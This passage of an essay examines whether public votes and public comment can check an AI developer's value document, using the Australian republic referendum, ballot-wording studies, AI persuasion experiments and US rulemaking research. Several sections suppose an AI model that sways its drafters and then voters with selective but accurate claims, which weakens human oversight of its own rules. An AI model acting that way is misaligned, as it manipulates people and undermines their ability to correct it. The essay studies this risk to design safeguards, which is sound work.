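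The prime minister, John Howard, opposed a republic, and his government controlled the wording of the question, but he did not choose the model alone. A convention of 152 delegates, half of them elected by the public, had met for two weeks in February 1998. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *1999 referendum reports statistics*, the delegates considered direct election, appointment by a special council and election by Parliament. They recommended the parliamentary model by 73 votes to 57, with 22 abstaining. The Australian Republican Movement, the main group campaigning for change, had pushed for that model because its leaders believed that direct election would require too many constitutional changes and guarantee defeat. Inside Story adds that the constitution, not Howard, required a vote on a specific model rather than on the general idea of a republic.

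So people who sincerely wanted a republic helped remove the version most voters preferred. Anyone trying to protect the monarchy by influencing the convention would have had good reason to push for the same decision, and the result would have looked no different from an honest misjudgement.

The survey shows that the choice of model split the republicans, but we can't be sure that direct election would have won. Some people who preferred a parliamentary appointment might have voted against it, and its opponents would have campaigned on the risk of a president and a prime minister who both claimed a popular mandate. Australian voters approved only eight of the 44 constitutional changes put to them in the twentieth century. Higley and McAllister also found that the most consistent influence on votes was how people felt about the link with Britain.

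In a value document, the missing option could be a principle that the developer never puts to the public. For example, a developer might let people choose between two ways of handling political questions but not ask whether a model should ever refuse the developer's orders. OpenAI's survey also left out the chain of command.

### When publicity helps

Supporters of ratification can reply that a public vote gives opponents ample opportunity to expose such choices. A written document makes that easier. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate the values in an AI constitution more easily than values derived from crowdworkers' unexplained judgments.

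Publicity works well against slanted wording if somebody has the money and motive to campaign and the objection is easy to explain. Proposition 23 had determined opponents, while Proposition 58 had almost none. A vote on a value document would probably involve both situations. Newspapers and campaigners would pay attention to clauses on erotica or suicide, but a clause on which of two conflicting instructions takes priority could get as little attention as a measure on local tax revenue. Publicity also depends on voters hearing from both sides, which persuasive AI systems could make less likely.

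Disclosing a default may do less to weaken its effect. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge. A default would therefore sway undecided voters more than those with firm views. A campaign could still help by giving people reasons to want another option, which a notice about the developer's default wouldn't do.

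In Australia, publicity could not make up for the lack of a direct-election option on the ballot. The convention was on national television, and voters knew that Parliament would choose the president. The government also gave the Yes and No committees a total of A$15 million. Two prominent supporters of direct election joined the No committee, and the No campaign attacked the proposal as a "politicians' republic". Voters heard this criticism but could act on it only by keeping the monarchy. When the ballot offers no better alternative, exposing a bad choice of options can help a drafter who wants nothing to change.

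### Who should write the question?

California's attorney general, an elected partisan, writes the titles of ballot measures, and Citrin and colleagues suggest giving the job to someone more neutral. In Britain, the independent Electoral Commission tests proposed referendum questions on members of the public and advises Parliament, which makes the final decision. In 2015 the government wanted to ask whether the United Kingdom should remain a member of the European Union. The commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" because the original question mentioned only one outcome, and Parliament accepted the change.

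Political opponents can also sometimes force changes to a slanted question. Howard's first version of the republic question mentioned a president appointed by Parliament but left out that this person would replace the Queen and Governor-General. Republicans complained that the wording favoured a No vote. Howard had to add the missing words because his own cabinet was divided and he needed votes from other parties in the Senate. A developer that organised its own referendum would face no such check unless the rules created one.

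Before the vote, an independent body could also measure how much the wording affects support. In 2016, the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *ballot initiatives how wording matters* randomly gave survey participants one of three versions of a Pennsylvania ballot question, including one in everyday language. If support for a value document changed sharply between accurate descriptions, the body could rewrite the summary or publish the difference. It could also require each summary to identify which existing rule would change and include an example of a model's answer before and after the change. Such a requirement would have made it much harder to leave the repeal out of Proposition 58's label.

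Even when the question is neutral, the drafter still controls the text being voted on. Like legislators, the people who write the question might have to rely on the developer to explain what a clause would do in training. Good information also doesn't always reach voters. In 1999, Australia's government paid to send every voter a neutral leaflet, but only about half the electorate understood how the Governor-General was appointed.

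### More than two options

When New Zealand considered changing its electoral system, it avoided Australia's problem by having voters choose the alternative first, so they knew exactly what it was before they made the final decision. In 1992 an advisory referendum asked voters whether they wanted to keep the existing system and, separately, which of four alternatives they preferred. People who wanted no change could still answer the second question. About 85% voted for change, and about 70% chose the same alternative, a form of proportional representation. That system then beat the existing one by 54% to 46% in a binding vote in 1993.

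The counting rule matters when opinion is more divided. Suppose the ballot in the earlier example offers "no change", an expert board and two kinds of citizens' panel. Of the 40 people who want a panel, 21 prefer one chosen by lottery and 19 prefer an elected one. If each person votes for a single option and the option with the most votes wins, "no change" wins with 35. A captured drafter could therefore defeat a popular idea by offering it in two versions.

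Letting voters rank the options would prevent this trick. The elected panel has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated first, and its 19 votes move to the panel chosen by lottery if that is those voters' second choice. The expert board is then last, and its 25 votes divide as before, with 15 going to the lottery panel and ten to no change. The lottery panel wins by 55 to 45. But ranking can't remove the majority cycles described earlier, and when a cycle exists, different ways of counting the same ballots can produce different winners.

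Long ballots also have drawbacks. Few people would read four complete value documents, so whoever summarizes them would gain influence. Varying the order of the options between voters could reduce any advantage from being listed first, but *Anchor-proofness in Voting* warns that random procedures in elections may raise concerns about transparency and legitimacy.

Somebody also has to decide which options qualify. If the developer decides, it can still leave out the option it fears most, so outsiders would need a way to add their own, such as a petition. Even a petition might not have put direct election on the ballot in Australia, because its supporters at the convention were few, poorly organised and divided over which version they wanted, and they would have had to agree on one first.

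## Is the public an independent check if AI can persuade it too?

Even when the options are well chosen and neutrally worded, the result of a vote depends on what voters believe about them. If the AI system that misled the drafters has also misled the voters, their approval adds little protection.

For example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of swaying the drafters, and the public has a 20% chance of passing the resulting slanted draft. The chance that a slanted text takes effect is then 10% (50% × 20%). If the same AI also advises the public and raises the 20% to 60%, that chance rises to 30%. The vote still helps, since the chance would be 50% without it, but it now reduces the risk by only two-fifths instead of four-fifths.

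The 20% figure may be too optimistic even if no AI advises the public. A persuader who knows which problems voters tend to overlook can steer the drafters towards a text that contains those problems.

### Mistakes that voters share

A large electorate can cope with scattered mistakes, because people who overrate a draft may offset those who underrate it, but it can't cope with a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters in Oregon's 1971 school budget elections acted as if almost none of the state aid to their schools existed, though it averaged about $229 per student. They inferred this from spending patterns and did not ask voters what they knew.

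This ignorance helped the officials who wrote the budgets. Voters who knew about the aid could have used some of it to lower their local taxes. Instead, each dollar of aid led to about a dollar of extra spending, which raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%. The mistake also made a no vote look more dangerous. With the aid included, nearly every district's reversion would have been enough to keep its schools open, so in many districts the threat of closure gained officials an extra 14% only because voters didn't know about the aid. We don't know whether officials encouraged the mistake.

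Voters on a value document could share a mistaken belief, such as that a no vote would leave the model with no safety rules, when the previous document would stay in force. A widely used AI adviser could correct that belief or spread it.

### How true evidence can mislead

A drafter can also win votes with true evidence. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, add this possibility to the setter model, in which the drafter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The voter does not know which policy he would most prefer, because that depends on facts he hasn't learned. For instance, how much freedom he wants an AI model to have may depend on how often a looser rule would lead to harm. The drafter chooses a test that reveals something about those facts and must report the result truthfully.

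Let the reversion be 0, the drafter's ideal 1 and the voter's unknown ideal m. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal. If the voter rejects a proposal p, the policy is 0 and his expected loss is E[m²], where E is the average over his beliefs about m. If he accepts, his expected loss is E[(p − m)²], which equals p² − 2pE[m] + E[m²]. Accepting is at least as good when p² ≤ 2pE[m], so he accepts any positive proposal up to twice his expected ideal point, or p ≤ 2E[m].

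Suppose his ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.6 to 1, where a negative ideal means he would want to move away from the drafter's position. The average is 0.2, so without any evidence a proposal of 0.4 is certain to pass.

Now the drafter runs a test that shows only whether the voter's ideal is above −1/3. If it is, the average of his possible ideals rises to 1/3, and he will accept a proposal of 2/3. The probability of this result is (4/3)/1.6, or about 0.83. If his ideal is below −1/3, he rejects the proposal and the reversion stays in place.

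The voter might instead learn his exact ideal from an independent adviser, without the drafter finding out what it is. The drafter's best proposal is then still 2/3, but the voter accepts it only if his ideal is at least 1/3.

| What the voter learns | Drafter's best proposal | Chance it passes | Drafter's expected loss | Voter's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 100% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
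| Whether his ideal is above −1/3 | 0.67 | 83% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| His exact ideal | 0.67 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.07 |

The drafter's test rules out the worst cases, but the voter still can't tell a good proposal from a mildly bad one. Half the time that he accepts the proposal of 2/3 after this test, he would have rejected it if he had known his exact ideal. On average the test doesn't help him, since he would do equally well by rejecting everything.

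A captured developer could similarly publish a sound test showing that a looser rule doesn't lead to disasters, without testing for smaller harms. Kim and colleagues find that selective evidence is most useful to a drafter who expects to disagree strongly with the voter. If the voter's ideal is certain to be on the drafter's side of the reversion, the drafter does best by revealing nothing.

The result depends on the drafter committing to report whatever the test shows. Careful voters would trust a developer less if it could run ten tests in private and publish the best one. Requiring developers to announce their tests in advance would fix that problem, but it would also give a captured developer the credibility it needs to sway voters. Voters are better protected if someone other than the developer chooses the test.

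Chatbots can also use true claims selectively. David Rand, who worked on two of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, warned in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### How far can a chatbot move people's opinions?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect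 remained.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 78% of its claims under other instructions and only 62% when told to rely on facts.

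The persuasion did not seem to depend on false claims. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A campaign for a slanted value document could therefore work without false claims, and fact-checkers would find little to correct.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates. More than 2,000 Americans took part, and about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). A chatbot favouring Donald Trump moved Harris supporters by more than two points, and the effects in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*). Most people would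 know much less about a value document than about a presidential candidate, so the larger effects found on policy issues are probably a better guide to how much AI could change their views of one.

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them.

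Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false. But most of the persuasion wore off. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To influence a vote, an AI campaign would have to reach people shortly beforehand or repeatedly.

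AI can also affect what gets onto a ballot. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour when models asked people to sign real British petitions. A persuasive AI could therefore help an honest group collect signatures for a rival value document, or help a captured drafter collect them for a decoy.

### Would voters have these conversations?

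In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which people seldom do in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

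The researchers treated a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure. The open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, though a broader measure of opinion showed a slight effect.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. People who did see the arguments were not much more persuaded, probably because a short aside is weaker than a full discussion. Users also rated the service as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

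This is good evidence that a developer would struggle to win a vote by slipping arguments into everyday chats. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures for late September 2026, when only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

A vote on a value document could be different, because the subject is AI itself and the text is long. Someone who wants to know what a clause in Claude's constitution means may well ask Claude, and so start a full conversation about the draft. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, and the model argued for the draft as effectively as in the experiment, the result would shift by at most about two points. If half did, it could shift by about ten.

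The open conversation also turned supporters of basic income against it more than it won over opponents. If that holds for other subjects, AI may be better at defeating a draft than at passing one. That would help a captured drafter who has slanted the current text and wants voters to reject a better one. But the result covers only one policy and comes from a comparison the researchers had not planned.

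A model might explain the draft without taking sides. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models told to argue for a position clearly moved people's opinions, while models that discussed the topic without such instructions had no significant effect. AI advisers may therefore be fairly safe if nobody has instructed or trained them to favour the draft. But voters can't easily check this, and the developer whose document is on the ballot controls both the instructions and the training.

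### Are drafters harder to persuade?

There is very little evidence on whether AI can persuade experts or officials. The experiments described here all tested persuasion on members of the public, and the debaters and canvassers took part as persuaders. One result suggests that knowledge may give some protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. But being well informed about a policy is very different from having spent years writing about ethics, as some drafters have.

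Drafters are also much more exposed to AI persuasion than voters are. People who write a document with help from AI, as Anthropic's drafters did, may discuss it with a model for months, while voters rarely have such long, detailed conversations with one. Tailored arguments added little in the British experiments, but those models had only a few facts about each person. A model working with a drafter might have detailed information about that person's reasoning.

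If exposure to their AI's arguments makes drafters easier to influence, a public vote becomes more useful, since most voters would not have heard those arguments from that AI. This advantage shrinks if voters then ask the same AI what to think of the draft.

### Diversity, rivals and warnings

Supporters of ratification can point out that a public debate differs from a survey in which each person talks to a chatbot alone. Voters have different jobs, religions and worries, so a nurse may spot a problem in a medical clause that no drafter noticed. Once she explains it publicly, other people don't need to find it themselves. This is a strong argument when a problem is easy to explain. But a diverse public may still be swayed by the same persuader. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and human persuaders, AI was clearly more persuasive in 45 of the 49 groups examined, which were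 defined by characteristics such as politics, age and personality.

Rival advisers could also cancel each other out. The Harris and Trump experiment suggests that AI can argue effectively for either side, so opponents of a draft could use it too. They may not need the best models, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose its most convincing replies.

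Equal access to AI wouldn't guarantee an equal contest, because the companies that supply the models decide which positions the models will argue for. In a vote on its own value document, a developer would be campaigning while also supplying the AI that many voters use for advice. Its model could answer every question about the draft politely and accurately, yet give a weak version of the case against it.

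Warnings reduce AI's persuasive effect, but much of it remains. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' views by about 48%. Also telling them which side the AI would take made no significant further difference. If a warning halved the 21-point effect of an open conversation, about ten points would remain.

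A notice to voters should explain that the AI adviser may favour one side, because telling them only that AI wrote something is less useful. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by almost ten points on average, and a label naming AI as the author did not significantly change that effect.

Warnings can also make people resist good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct mistaken beliefs about economics among 2,144 Americans. When the researchers first told people that the model was biased against their political party, the correction was 28% less effective, and people argued back more. A captured drafter could use the same tactic to discredit an independent AI adviser that had found a real flaw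 in the draft.

### How to keep the check independent

Voters should be able to get advice from several models, including some from companies with no stake in the result. Even those models may share blind spots, because developers train them on much of the same text, so agreement between three models is less reassuring than agreement between three people who reached their views separately. But partly independent advice is still useful. In the opening example, if better advice cut the public's chance of passing a slanted draft from 60% to 30%, the overall risk would halve to 15%.

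AI advisers also need rules. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes an attempt to limit how existing chatbots inform voters by giving them written instructions. Its designers want to use the models' ability to summarise large amounts of information, adjust to a person's knowledge and answer in dozens of languages, but they warn about false statements and political bias. Written instructions require few resources and are easy for outsiders to inspect, but they can't guarantee that the underlying model will be fair, particularly when its developer wrote the document being put to the public.

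Independent auditors could test for hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can send the chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. For a value document, auditors could ask each major model for the best case for and against the draft, then publish the answers side by side. They could spot a sudden change during the campaign fairly easily, but a slant present from the start would be harder to find, which is another reason to compare models from different companies.

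Developers should also publish records of how they used AI in drafting, including which model suggested or rewrote each clause and what the drafters asked it to do. If Claude had proposed a clause about when people may shut Claude down, voters would know to look elsewhere for an explanation of it. The records would be incomplete, since a drafter could pick up an idea in a private chat and present it as their own, but they would still show some cases where drafters and voters got their advice from the same source.

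An independent body should choose the tests used to show what a clause does in practice, as the selective-evidence model implies. The rules could also require a second vote several months after the first before a major change took effect, because most of the persuasion in the experiments faded within months. A well-funded campaign could start again before the second vote, but opponents would have had time to examine its claims.

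## What do public comments change in a draft?

Public comment lets people object to a draft and suggest better wording, but not vote on it. The best evidence of its effects comes from the United States, where federal agencies have had to invite comments on most new regulations since 1946. Agencies change their drafts a lot before adopting them, but it is hard to show that comments are the main reason. People who reach the drafters before a draft is published seem to have more influence than people who comment afterwards.

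### How notice-and-comment works

Congress often passes broad laws and leaves agencies to write the detailed rules. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues a final rule. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* describes how staff or contractors then group form letters, split long comments into parts, and match each part with the section of the rule it would change.

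An agency can reject any comment, however popular, but it can't ignore a significant one. For decades, courts treated a failure to respond as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. Levin (2025) explains that about a decade ago, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court recast this as a procedural duty to consider and respond to comments. A court can strike down a rule if the agency neglects this duty. People who raise no objection during the comment period usually can't raise it in court, so organised groups often write with a lawsuit in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found such groups "packing the record" with huge submissions, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

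Courts also limit how far a final rule can depart from the draft. If an agency adds something that nobody could have expected, it may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Cutting a clause is safer, because people have already had a chance to comment on it. The limit protects the public from surprises, but it also gives an agency a reason to turn down commenters' ambitious suggestions.

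An agency can skip the comment period in some cases, such as emergencies. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes "interim final rules", which take effect immediately and are open to comment afterwards. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it asked for objections to a Model Spec it had already finished.

AI developers have no comparable duty to answer objections, and no court will throw out a value document because its drafters ignored the public. The American results may therefore overstate what commenters could expect from a developer, although a company also has to consider its customers.

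### How much do drafts change?

*Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey, 2026) compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026. Software broke each rule into separate obligations, such as a duty to inspect equipment, and looked for the same obligations in the final text. It found that 32% survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the draft. Leahey concludes that the process works more like a filter than line-by-line editing.

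"Survival" here means similar wording and sentence structure. If an agency rewrote a duty from scratch but kept its effect, the software would probably count one obligation as removed and another as new. Leahey acknowledges this and says the 32% may be right only in direction.

Other ways of matching clauses give very different results. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match provisions by meaning in 6,954 rulemakings and found that agencies kept about 49% of proposed provisions unchanged, modified 8% and dropped 43%. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) studied Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules and found that the agency dropped less than 2% of proposed obligations, left about 48% unchanged and revised the rest.

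Differences between agencies may explain part of the gap. Leahey found that 57% of obligations survived at the Treasury and only 19% at the Interior Department. The matching method also has a large effect. Fan and Yao counted an obligation as dropped only if nothing in the final rule resembled it even moderately, so they may have paired some deleted clauses with similar ones elsewhere. When they required a match to be in the same numbered section, the share of substantially modified obligations rose from 27% to 62%, because the EPA often renumbers its rules.

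Agencies clearly revise their drafts, but Leahey's figure doesn't mean the public defeats two-thirds of what drafters ask for. A captured drafter could reword a clause without changing its effect, and someone who simply compared the texts would count the new wording as a concession.

### Did the comments cause the changes?

Fan and Yao looked for a link between comments and changes to particular obligations. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring ones that had attracted attention, and could track obligations in 29 of them. A language model matched about 70,000 comments against 12,243 proposed obligations. Commenters had addressed only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%.

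The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. However, a controversial rule may attract more comments and change more for other reasons. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the heavily discussed ones had about 1.5 times the odds of being revised. The 95% range, 0.83 to 2.87, includes both no effect and a fairly large one.

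Support or opposition from commenters made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised an obligation. The agency revised 62.3% of obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. If staff had simply counted objections, they should have revised the opposed obligations more often.

Fan and Yao's figures imply that at least 89% of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. Fan and Yao suggest that most changes had other causes, such as White House review, legal deadlines, the threat of lawsuits and second thoughts among staff.

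But the study probably missed many of the comments that mattered. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, a format that many organisations use, and the researchers included only 1,634 of these. They could analyse only about a third of the comments in the rulemakings they chose. Trade associations may have written long letters about some of the obligations that seemed to attract no attention.

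Agencies' published replies are also an unreliable guide to which comments had influence. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

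If an agency cites a comment but doesn't change the draft, it may be because the commenter supported the draft or asked for something illegal. And if the agency does change the text, it may have had other reasons. Still, a developer that published a thoughtful reply to every objection would not have shown that the objections made any difference.

Shared wording is better evidence that comments matter. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used a language model to compare them with provisions that agencies had modified or added:

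| Type of provision | Agency used the comment's wording | Agency used its substance in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Modified after the draft | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| New in the final rule | 26% | 32% |

Human reviewers checked a sample of the cases in which the model had found borrowed wording and confirmed 80% of them. Borrowed wording is harder to attribute to coincidence than a revision alone. But the percentages cover only comments that the researchers had matched to a changed or new clause, so they don't measure a commenter's overall chance of success. A lobbyist might also have suggested the same words to officials in a meeting.

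Commenters are most likely to succeed when they ask for small changes. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied in most detail to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy because of them. OpenAI's response to its 2025 survey fits this pattern, since the company adopted a clarification and refused a change of principle.

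### Influence before publication

By the time the public sees a draft, its drafters have already chosen the problem, the approach and most of the wording. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before this point, when they most need information and are most open to alternatives. Anyone trying to influence a few drafters would therefore have an obvious reason to act before the draft is published.

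Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted who had contacted the EPA about 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution from industry. The EPA didn't have to record contacts before publication, but it had logged an average of 178 per rule, nearly all of them with industry:

| Average number per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts before the draft was public | 170 | 0.7 |
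| Formal comments on the draft | 35 | 2.4 |

About half of industry's early contacts with the EPA, an average of 86 per rule, involved the agency's formal requests for information. The law required the EPA to base its limits on the cleanest existing plants, so the agency had to ask companies how their plants worked. The other 84 were informal letters, calls and meetings. State regulators averaged nine contacts per rule.

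Some companies even wrote the draft themselves. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's own practices into a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, before the EPA had really started work. The official said the document had "a tremendous impact". An AI developer's drafters might be just as grateful for a well-researched text on a subject they knew little about, whether it came from a lobbyist or an AI model.

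Comments did little to correct the imbalance. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule in response to comments, and 83% of these changes weakened the rule. These figures are uncertain because the students who classified the changes often disagreed and could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. The researchers also assumed that industry was behind every request to weaken a rule.

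The text could also change after the comment period ended. The EPA later revised about 70% of the 90 rules an average of five times each, mostly without another comment period. If a developer consulted people on a value document and then edited it freely, they would similarly have no say in the later changes.

Industry may not dominate to the same extent in AI policy. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study didn't measure what agencies did with the comments or what companies told officials in private.

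Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, examined whether private conversations with officials influence rules. She chose 19 transport rules on which agencies had asked for comments before writing a proposal, which gave her a list of interested people to phone. Of the 126 who answered the question, 49 said they had also spoken or written to officials off the record. Their estimated chance of the rule moving in the direction they wanted was 82%, compared with 58% for people without such contacts.

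Officials may have talked more to people they already agreed with, so the private contacts may not have caused the whole difference. Yackee measured only whether an agency moved towards more or less regulation. Government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39% of the people with private contacts, compared with 31% for businesses.

Public comments can also affect a rule when an agency formally invites them before writing its proposal, according to a 2009 study by Naughton and colleagues that Yackee cites. A developer that wants public comments to affect its value document could therefore ask people what the document should cover before its staff write a draft. Outsiders could then compare the draft with the concerns people raised.

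Share prices show how much investors think a rule is worth to a company. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, tracked prices in the minutes and hours after the Federal Reserve announced rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law passed after the 2008 crisis. Firms that had met officials before a proposal gained tens of billions of dollars more than expected and did better than their most similar competitors. When the final rules came out, firms that had sent comments did about as well as their closest competitors.

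Libgober is confident that the announcements moved the prices, but less sure that the firms gained because they had lobbied. He suggests that meetings are worth more than comments because they reach senior officials while they still have the most freedom to choose. Comments arrive later and are less likely to reach the people who decide.

Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker found a similar early advantage at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They compared more than 65,000 comment letters with 417 proposed rules, as they describe in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC's drafts matched firms' stated views 64% of the time and small investors' views 39% of the time. The letters can't have caused this, because people wrote them after seeing the drafts. Either firms had influenced the SEC earlier, or it already agreed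 with them.

By the time the SEC adopted a provision, the firms' advantage over the average letter writer had shrunk from about eight percentage points to about one. Small investors did better than average only on provisions the SEC dropped. The researchers interpret this as a kind of veto, since abandoning a provision is often easier than rewriting it, though they don't claim to have shown causation. If they are right, comments can help remove a bad clause from a value document but are less likely to add a missing one.

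### Asking for too much on purpose

The amount a draft changes would be a poor measure of the public's power even if researchers could count every change, because the drafter chooses the starting point. A drafter who expects complaints can ask for more than they want, then give up the excess to look responsive. Wagner and colleagues consider whether the EPA published very strict drafts because it expected industry to demand cuts. Libgober's 2020 article, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking*, models the problem by treating both the draft and people's decisions to comment on it as strategic.

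Suppose three drafters each want a value document at 7 on the earlier scale from 0 (most cautious) to 10 (most permissive), while most of the public would prefer 4:

| What the drafter does | Published draft | Final text | Visible change | Real effect of public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listens to comments | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks for too much | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderates in advance | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

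One of the first two drafters asked for more than they wanted and ended up with exactly what they wanted. The third changed nothing after the comments because they had already given way. Someone comparing only the published texts would think that the public had influenced the first two drafters equally and the third not at all.

American law makes over-proposing fairly easy, since an agency takes less legal risk by cutting a clause than by adding one. Leahey found that removals far outnumber modifications, which we would expect if over-proposing were common, but also if honest officials proposed many ideas and kept the best ones. Fan and Yao found that the EPA rarely dropped an obligation entirely, which is a reason to doubt that it often padded its drafts with extra clauses, though it could still have set a limit too strictly and then relaxed it.

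Over-proposing also has risks for the drafter. An extreme draft may provoke a campaign that wins more concessions than the drafter had planned. Or people may not object, which would leave an honest agency with a stricter rule than it wanted. A captured drafter at an AI company would probably be happy if no one objected.

Outsiders could detect the tactic more easily if they could see earlier drafts and a record of who had contacted the drafters. Yackee discusses a similar reform that would require agencies to disclose private contacts made before a proposal. She warns that it could discourage people from sharing information that drafters need. As a compromise, a developer could give these records to an independent auditor immediately and publish them once the document was final.

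### When many people object

Comments have sometimes overturned an important part of a draft. In December 1997, the US Department of Agriculture proposed the first national standards for organic food. The draft left open whether food produced with genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge could be called organic. More than 275,000 comments arrived, most of them critical, and the final rule in 2000 banned all three practices. The objection was easy to explain and concerned products that people bought every week.

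A large number of comments is not enough on its own to change a draft. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. Many came from organised campaigns, and the commission went ahead with the repeal. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes a study of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 EPA proposals between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to most comments procedurally, but the campaigns did not lead to substantive changes.

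Campaigns may work better through politicians. In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord identified coalitions lobbying on a random sample of rules and checked whether each got what it wanted. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* to the same project finds that campaigns are most likely to have an effect by attracting their attention. But news coverage might attract both campaigners and politicians to the same rules, so campaigns may not be the only reason politicians get involved. Unlike agencies, AI developers don't depend on Congress for their budgets and powers, but they have reason to fear new laws.

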